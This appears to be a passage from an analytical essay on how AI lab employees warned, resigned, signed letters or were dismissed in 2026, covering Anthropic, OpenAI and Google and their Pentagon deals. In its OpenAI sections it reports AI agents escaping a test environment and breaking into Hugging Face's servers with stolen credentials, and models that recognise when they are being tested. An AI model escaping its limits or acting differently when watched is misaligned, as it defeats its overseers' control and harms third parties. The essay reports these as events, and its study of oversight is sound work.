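Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees get to keep their shares only after six. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that Nolan says could approach $2 trillion. Someone who cared mainly about money would have waited two more months, so Coxon's timing is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he wrote. The timing also helped his credibility, because he could say he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

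Still, he had less to lose than many of his colleagues. He had been at Anthropic only briefly, and paddo cites a report that he joined as late as July, which would have put his first shares about four months away instead of two. He kept his equity in OpenAI. He also quickly became famous, and he told *Wired* that he might become an independent commentator or work for an auditing agency. By contrast, Snowden and Gun risked prison, and a long-serving researcher who resigned before vesting might lose a fortune.

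### Whose lives?

"Our lives" includes Coxon's own. Unlike a Theranos technician worried about a stranger's blood test, he had a selfish reason to want the race to stop, though it can't have been much of a reason to resign.

Suppose his resignation lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which seems generous for a single employee. If he valued his own life at $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, the reduction in his own risk was worth $10 to him. Across the world's eight billion people, the same reduction would save 8,000 lives on average. Concern for others, or a belief that the work was wrong, explains his resignation far better than self-preservation does.

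By including himself, Coxon may also have made the harm easier to picture. He urged other lab researchers to consider "what the next few years will actually feel like", which asks them to imagine their own lives rather than an anonymous population. Snowden did much the same when he told viewers that "you" might fall under suspicion. The posts don't show whether Coxon had persuaded himself this way or only thought it would persuade his colleagues.

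### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In a milder official response, Anthropic told *Wired* that it had always acknowledged the dangers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The company has also argued that legally enforceable ways for developers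 to coordinate could help.

Hubinger's reply helps to rule out some explanations for Coxon's departure. Both men took extinction seriously, would die in it themselves, and could name no victim more specific than "all humans". Because only Coxon left, neither personal risk nor the anonymity of the victims explains the difference. They seem to have disagreed about whether working at Anthropic makes the outcome better or worse. Chat GPT Is Eating the World makes the case for staying, asking whether Coxon would have done more good by pressing his concerns from inside. An employee who says nothing in public may therefore care as much as one who resigns.

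In July, employees across the leading labs had already signed a joint letter calling for ways to slow AI development deliberately. Nolan counts more than 1,300 signatories, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) gives the number as more than 1,100. Signing with a thousand colleagues is much safer than speaking alone, but each signer may feel that their own signature hardly matters, as diffusion of responsibility would predict.

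### Warnings inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two OpenAI employees had seen the danger months earlier.

OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* report. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

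The warning was internal at first and became an anonymous disclosure when the two employees spoke to the *Times* without authorisation and its reporters saw messages from the exchange. The paper published the story on 29 September, about two months after the break-in became public. Unlike Coxon's posts, the emails are evidence that a regulator could use, because they show what executives knew before anything went wrong.

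When the employees wrote to the executives, they were trying to prevent a harm that had not happened, and no one could have named Hugging Face as the victim. The reported emails concern a failure of procedure. Pierson's first email about Boeing's factory was similar. Reporters look for ignored warnings after a disaster, so they may have missed equally worried emails from other employees about dangers that never materialised.

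AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from November, describes staff who raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

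Five people told Reuters about this after OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room and prosecutors charged one of its engineers with planting it. Such a theft would harm OpenAI first, so these employees were partly protecting their employer, and loyalty to the company would have favoured their warning. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and had acted decisively on the risks it found.

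### Three dismissals

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg source who said the three had given an outside testing group company details, including some about how OpenAI builds its systems. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) reports a later statement in which OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations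 of clear policies. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

The three gave their own version in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
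- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her the access for recruiting, she said, and had not removed it when she asked.
- Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the letter said he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

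The letter also denied that the researchers had leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece on the researchers' side, adds that Wang said she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch wrote the piece with Amber Scorah, who supports AI whistleblowers, and Alex Turner, who had himself resigned from an AI lab.

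OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee whose job is to talk to an auditor might still share something the company had not approved, especially if the limits were vague.

By the researchers' account, OpenAI had authorised the contact, so they were not whistleblowing before their dismissal. OpenAI says they mishandled secrets, but its public statements do not describe an attempt to expose wrongdoing. Only the letter was clearly a public warning. It listed the loss of the ability to monitor advanced models, weaker access for outside auditors, and a culture in which staff are "afraid to speak" up. These are failures of oversight with no identifiable victim, and the letter gave no date for any disaster.

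The dismissals are better evidence of the risks of speaking out than of the motives for it. Colleagues who believe Korbak's account of why he lost his job will see more risk even in approved conversations with an auditor, whether or not his account is correct. Colleagues who believe OpenAI may conclude only that they should follow the confidentiality rules, but an employee who wanted to expose a plot would probably have to break those rules.

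### Did an incident come first?

| Who | What they did | Harm they named | Incident beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn signatories, 2024 | Public letter with few new facts | A reckless race to build advanced AI | None comparable to the 2026 break-ins |
| Jacob Coxon | Protest resignation | Human extinction, including his own death | Hugging Face and other break-ins |
| Two OpenAI employees | Internal warning, then anonymous disclosure | Poor monitoring of models during tests | None before the emails; Hugging Face before the disclosure |
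| OpenAI staff worried about security | Internal warnings over several years, then anonymous disclosure | Theft of technology by outsiders | None identified before the first warnings; the recording device before the disclosure |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Disputed contact with outsiders, then a public letter | Loss of monitoring and outside oversight | Hugging Face, then their own dismissal |

AI lab staff gave warnings without waiting for a concrete incident. Both groups of OpenAI employees complained internally before the events that made their complaints newsworthy. Staff also protested publicly before those events. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face break-in.

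After the incidents, OpenAI employees disclosed information outside the company, as happened at Boeing after the second crash. The incidents may have convinced staff that the danger was real. They also gave reporters a reason to ask questions, which may have prompted the disclosures. At Theranos, Cheung spoke to a journalist only after he contacted her. The published accounts don't show whether the danger or the reporters' questions mattered more to the OpenAI employees.

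Coxon said the danger was evident in the summer's incidents, but Mills reports that Coxon's breaking point was competitive pressure combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor. Coxon described models that recognise when researchers are testing them as "just a daily fact" of the work. He could see this for himself, so the harm may have felt less remote to him than the word "extinction" suggests.

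The incidents seem to have changed the public's response to warnings more clearly than they changed the staff who gave them. By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's. Coxon attributed this to timing after the break-outs, while paddo credits the senior colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said. Coxon had also given the *Wall Street Journal* the story in advance, which may have helped. A researcher who noticed the public's new interest in September had better reason than Leike did to think a resignation would achieve something.

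Hugging Face was an identifiable victim, but the staff who gave these warnings hardly presented it as one, and nobody resigned on its behalf. Marks mentioned AIs that had broken into "real-world companies" as proof that developers can't reliably control their systems. The break-in mattered to him as evidence of a much larger risk.

### Extinction and a power grab

AI lab staff who warn of extinction show that employees can speak up about diffuse, uncertain future harm. Extinction is also not obviously more or less likely than a power grab. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction overlaps with the 2% to 20% that members of the AI Futures Project gave for a chief executive becoming dictator, although their figures assume that AI itself does not take over.

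But extinction would also kill the executives. Amodei could agree with Coxon because neither wants extinction, though they disagree about how to prevent it. An executive planning a power grab wants the outcome and would deny the plan. A colleague who backed up an accusation of such a plan would be calling the boss a criminal, whereas Hubinger was confirming a fear his boss shared.

Secrecy makes corroboration even harder. Coxon described a belief that people across his company held, so others could confirm it within a day. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a few compliant employees each grant an unusual request, and nobody else sees anything. If one of them resigned and posted that the company was gambling with the public's freedom, most colleagues could honestly say they didn't know what the post was about.

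Someone who resigns in protest over a race that everyone can see gives up little evidence by leaving. Resigning would also be less useful for someone who has noticed that an executive's account is exempt from logging, because they would lose the chance to find out why. Unless they took proof with them or told an investigator where to look, their warning would sound like the many general ones before it.

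Insiders might also gain from siding with a lab's leadership. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. Their threat helped restore him to power, against the decision of the board that was supposed to oversee him. Platformer points out that the employees' equity stood to be worth millions of dollars if the company stayed on its commercial path, though many of them may sincerely have thought that the board was wrong.

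The more likely an insider is to stop a takeover by disclosing it, the more a promised share of the spoils would deter them. An ordinary employee with little chance of stopping it would put little of their share at risk by speaking. But suppose a member of the inner circle has proof that gives them a one in ten chance of stopping the takeover, and would gain 10,000 units if it succeeded. Speaking would lower their expected gain by 1,000 units, on top of the usual risk to a career. The promise of wealth or office would therefore work best on the people whose evidence could stop the takeover.

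Outside evaluators might be easier to reach than people in that circle, since they don't hold the company's shares or owe its chief executive their careers. Altman said in September 2026 that giving them "employee-like access" was a great idea. METR's access was for investigating AI agents that had escaped their limits, but an evaluator who could read logs and track computing use might also notice a secret project if staff felt free to explain what the records meant.

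Tighter security could make it harder for insiders to discover wrongdoing. The OpenAI employees who complained to the board had good reasons for wanting fewer people to be able to see the company's code. In August, according to AsiaOne, the executive in charge of the effort reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. Restricting access makes it harder for a spy to steal a model, but it also makes it harder for an engineer on another team to stumble on code that makes the model secretly loyal to someone.

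## AI lab staff who objected to surveillance and military uses

In the first half of 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI objected to the possibility that the US government would use their models to watch its own citizens and to kill without a human making the decision. Their concern was closer to a power grab than to Coxon's fear that AI might kill everyone, including the people in charge of building it. The state would hold the power rather than a chief executive, but the harm was partly political, lay mostly in the future and would fall on people nobody could identify.

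The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. OpenAI, xAI and eventually Google accepted the Pentagon's terms.

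The word "lawful" offered limited protection because, legal experts told Nolan, US agencies can legally buy commercial data about Americans and have AI analyse it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Staff who objected therefore couldn't point to a crime and had to argue that the practice was illegitimate in Near and Miceli's sense.

### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, former research scientist Alex Turner (2026) traces his resignation to January 2026, when Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agents killed at least two people. A summary in his newsletter, turntrout, names them as Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and set out to end these sales.

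In February Turner wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly condemned Pretti's killing. Dean suggested emailing three chief executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud. Turner emailed all three, urging them to end Google's work with DHS. He says none replied.

The campaign broadened on 25 February, when Turner read that Anthropic had two days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He worried that Google would give in too. The next day he posted a call to "stand strong with Anthropic" in an internal discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. Turner noted their names and approached them privately about a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that allowed mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. About 250 people signed within a day or two.

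In March, Turner signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon and persuaded Dean to sign it too. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report that the Google signatures made some officials warier of relying on the company.

He also used his holiday to write a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon as an alternative. Its two main standards were that humans keep appropriate control over each use of force, and that Google's AI not be used to turn bulk data into intelligence about people not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff would advise on contracts, and a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose any cases where management overruled it.

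Turner proposed over lunch on 17 March that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Their subordinates seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months, and the two senior staff never gave him one.

Google signed its deal at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Turner found out at 11:45 that night from a group chat. Under the terms he quotes from press reports, the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google can't veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

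Experts told Nolan that the "should not" wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said OpenAI's contract seemed to include a real guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance, though other parts of the contract might undermine it.

Turner publicly called Google's terms "shameful" while he was still employed. He left on 9 June, according to his account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He was unemployed when he published it and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

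### Did the two deaths cause the resignation?

Turner cites particular victims as a motive more directly than Snowden or Haugen did. A regular reminder on his phone shows him a picture of Pretti. He writes that when he was scared, he thought about Minneapolis and agents shooting people in the street. He believes a conventionally "responsible" researcher would have posted a tweet and sent a worried message to a manager, and that anger made him go further.

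The dates support part of this account. He emailed the three executives about DHS more than two weeks before his campaign came to focus on Anthropic's deadline, so he did not add the deaths to his account only in hindsight.

But Turner couldn't save Good or Pretti, who were already dead, the way someone could still help a patient about to get a false blood test result or a sick child in a charity appeal. Turner also describes anger more than sympathy, which fits Small and Loewenstein's idea that people feel more strongly about a particular wrongdoer. The agents didn't work for Google, though, so he directed his efforts at a company that supplied their employer.

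He also stayed at Google for months after learning of its business with DHS, and resigned after it signed a contract with the Pentagon. Nobody could identify the people whom an autonomous weapon might kill or an AI system might profile under that contract. If concern for identifiable victims had determined when he left, the DHS contracts would have been the more obvious reason to resign. But he may have stayed that long only because he still hoped to persuade the company to change course.

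Turner's email to the executives did not name Good or Pretti. He wrote about due process, more than 1,000 people missing from one detention site, and the risk to Google's reputation. His public essay opened with the killings. He may have thought executives would respond better to a business argument, so leaving the two deaths out of the email doesn't mean he had stopped thinking about them. The difference between the email and the essay shows how much an insider's choice of which victims to mention can depend on the audience, as Haugen's testimony also suggested.

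He was concerned about AI and weapons before the killings. He had spent years in the laboratory of Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons. He says he wanted Google DeepMind to keep its existing commitments, which included a 2018 pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

The deaths probably brought out this existing concern and accounted for much of its strength, but they explain the resignation itself less well. Turner had been thinking of leaving since February, when he realised that Google would probably sign, and he guesses he would have stayed a few months longer if Google had not signed.

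René Mayrhofer, a senior engineer in Android security, also resigned after the deal, and his reasons suggest that a named victim wasn't necessary to prompt a resignation. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reports that he wrote that he was a pacifist and had decided long ago not to work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare. He also objected that Google had abandoned its climate goals and no longer debated such decisions with staff.

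Under the decision rule for insiders, Turner seems to have had different motives for campaigning and for leaving. During the campaign he thought hard about q, the chance that acting would prevent harm. He dismissed sit-ins, strikes and even the resignation of 100 ordinary engineers as ineffective, and concentrated on Dean because he thought Google couldn't do without him. After Google signed, he didn't claim that leaving would reverse the decision. He writes, "My brain said 'no,'" which sounds more like m, the value of acting rightly whatever the result.

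### The people who declined

Turner says nearly all the senior people he approached declined to act. The table gives his account, along with any explanation they offered.

| Person | What Turner wanted | What he says happened | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian | An end to Google's work with DHS | They did not reply | Google says immigration agents use commercially available cloud services |
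| Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist | A public statement supporting Anthropic | His office declined | His office gave Turner no reason |
| Stuart Russell and his association for safe and ethical AI | A statement, for which Russell promised a poll of members | Neither the poll nor the statement appeared | Its director cited lack of time, and later that Anthropic had already refused |
| Jeff Dean | A threat to resign if Google signed | He signed the legal brief, but Turner doubts that he made the threat | Turner keeps their conversation private |
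| Demis Hassabis | Support for the 25-page proposal | He passed it to policy staff, who never gave a verdict | He has defended working with governments in general |

Russell also took a narrower position than Turner had hoped. When Turner questioned him at a conference in Paris, Russell defended Anthropic's right to refuse the Pentagon without facing economic destruction. But he said that whether Google and OpenAI took the same stand seemed "up to them".

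Hassabis had explained his position before the Pentagon deal. After Google dropped its published bans on weapons and surveillance work in 2025, he told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would win. He said Google's principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He also told his biographer that he doubted a governance board would act well in a real crisis, and that it was better to earn trust and have a say in decisions.

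Turner replies that a person taking part in the talks faces the same pressure as a board, with shares and friendships at stake and no duty to explain anything. He argues that Hassabis's participation achieved little, because the contract has no binding limits. But no one outside the talks knows what the contract would have said without Hassabis. Turner also acknowledges a report that Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms in February after an internal ethics review, so internal objections can sometimes stop a particular project.

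Turner's judgement of Dean relies on a similar inference. He thinks a threat to resign would have produced at least some binding terms, so Dean probably never made one. But Google might equally have heard the threat and signed anyway, because it had seen how the government treated Anthropic. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his own proposal.

Dean did leave Google in August. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports that he left on good terms to start a company in which Google is investing. His co-founder, Sanjay Ghemawat, gave a reason unrelated to the Pentagon. He said they wanted to build things differently from Google, as quoted in *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits*.

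Turner avoids quoting private conversations and tells readers to take into account that they can't check his descriptions of them. Even so, his account counts against the idea that people stay silent because there is no identifiable victim to move them. Russell had spent more than a decade warning about weapons whose victims nobody could name. Turner suspects the silence was partly due to fear of the Trump administration. If he is right, these people cared about statistical victims but thought speaking out was too risky.

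### Caitlin Kalinowski and OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, announced her resignation about a week later. In her post, quoted in WBHM's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, she accepted that AI has an important role in national security but said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

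Many reports called Kalinowski the head of robotics at OpenAI. The Decoder (2026) later corrected this, explaining that other people led the robotics and consumer hardware divisions.

Caitlin Kalinowski's complaint about OpenAI's Pentagon deal concerned procedure, and she mentioned no victim. In a follow-up post, she called the matter "a governance concern first and foremost", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal*. The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal* quotes her as saying that OpenAI announced the deal "without the guardrails defined".

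She also did not direct public anger at a particular wrongdoer. She expressed "deep respect" for Sam Altman and said she was proud of what the team had built. As she presented it, her decision does not seem to have been motivated by an identifiable victim or culprit. It fits the prediction that principle can move insiders to object to how an organisation makes a decision before anyone gets hurt. She may also have had private motives, and because she plans to stay in the industry, she has reason to be polite about a former boss.

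OpenAI told NPR that its agreement created "a workable path" for responsible national security uses and ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the company claimed to share Kalinowski's limits. But Nolan reports that Altman publicly apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. He thereby conceded much of Kalinowski's point about haste, though he was responding to a much wider backlash that included customer boycotts.

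### The employee letters

Far more people signed letters than resigned. In late February, staff at Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder first counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google. The total later reached almost 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

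The signatories argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies through fear that others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (reproduced in Reece, 2026). Employees can see from a public list of names how many others object. This helps with the problem in Choo and colleagues' experiment, in which insiders with only altruistic reasons to speak up did so less often when someone else could.

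OpenAI still announced its deal within days of the letter, but more staff then took a public position. In March, Google and OpenAI employees filed a legal brief in support of Anthropic, a competitor. Fortune (2026) describes the brief as an unusual show of solidarity.

On 27 April, about 600 Google employees, more than 20 of them directors or vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power", they wrote, adding that the systems also make mistakes (text in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026)). By early May, around 1,000 people had signed the request.

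That sentence comes closer to describing a power grab than anything Coxon or the Right to Warn signatories wrote. The immediate worry was about the Pentagon, but it could also apply to a lab's leaders. Both governments and companies could use the routes to a coup that Forethought describes, such as replacing people who might refuse an order.

The signatories also felt that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). This reason for acting did not involve picturing anyone. Jones uses "proximity" to mean closeness to the victims, but these employees meant their closeness to the technology that could cause the harm. Unlike a charity donor, a Gemini engineer whose work ends up in a weapon has helped to build it.

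The signatories of a letter may care about a larger and more anonymous group than the letter mentions. Turner's petition to Dean asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans, but many signatories opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world. They left this out "to increase the probability of achieving our request", according to a footnote that the *New York Times* quoted. Turner now regrets the compromise.

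Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and planned to continue. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, argued that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies, according to *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended an existing contract, and that the amendment included API access to its models.

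IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recalls that in 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. An anonymous DeepMind researcher added that automation was shrinking the workforce and weakening internal pressure. Automation may therefore reduce both the influence of staff who object openly and the number of people who might witness a secret plot.

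### Signing, resigning and revealing

| Act | What outsiders learn | Likely cost to the employee | Who did it here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing with many others | How many staff oppose a policy | Usually small, and shared | Roughly 1,000 people for each of the two largest letters |
| Resigning over a deal already reported | That someone objects enough to leave | A job, and perhaps shares | Turner, Kalinowski and Mayrhofer |
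| Revealing a hidden plan | Facts the organisation was keeping secret | A job, and possibly a lawsuit or prison | None of the named staff |

Most people who object seem to stop at the least demanding of these acts. Turner knew of only one other person, Mayrhofer, who left Google over the deal. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that "multiple employees" publicly gave the deal as their reason for resigning. Even ten resignations would be only about one for every 100 signatures on the April letter. Some signatories no doubt cared less than Turner, but others had families to support or thought they could do more by staying.

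Some DeepMind staff looked for a way to put more pressure on Google than a letter would, without losing their jobs. Fortune (2026) reported in May on a union bid whose supporters discussed abstaining from work on core products such as the Gemini assistant.

When Turner, Kalinowski and the signatories protested publicly, the main facts were already known. OpenAI had announced its deal. The *New York Times*, *The Information* and other outlets had reported on Google's negotiations or its contract before Turner resigned. His essay contains new information, especially about how executives handled his proposal, but he left out much of what people told him in private. During the internal campaign he refused to speak to journalists, even off the record, because he wanted to change the company from within.

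The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google never announced its deal internally and that many staff didn't know about it. The April letter gathered its first signatures after news of the likely deal leaked, and outsiders know the contract's terms because *The Information* obtained them. The source could have been a Google employee, a Pentagon official or someone else, and nobody outside knows the motive. The open protests depended on this leaking, which is the act most like exposing a power grab but provides the least evidence about what drives insiders.

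A power grab would be harder to protest against in these ways. If only five people know about a plan, nobody can collect 600 signatures against it, and circulating a letter among the five would alert the people behind it. Turner saw another weakness in coalitions, even when the issue is public. He thought that if several senior employees threatened to leave together, management could offer some of them a $15 million retention bonus, leaving the rest unsure whom they could count on. This is partly why he put his hopes in Dean alone.

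Google's contract may also prevent its own employees from seeing any misuse of Gemini. Turner guesses that the model will run on servers inside the military's isolated network, where Google could not see what anyone asks it to do. If he is right, only military staff and contractors with security clearances could see Gemini compiling profiles of the government's critics, and they would risk prison for disclosing it, as Snowden did.
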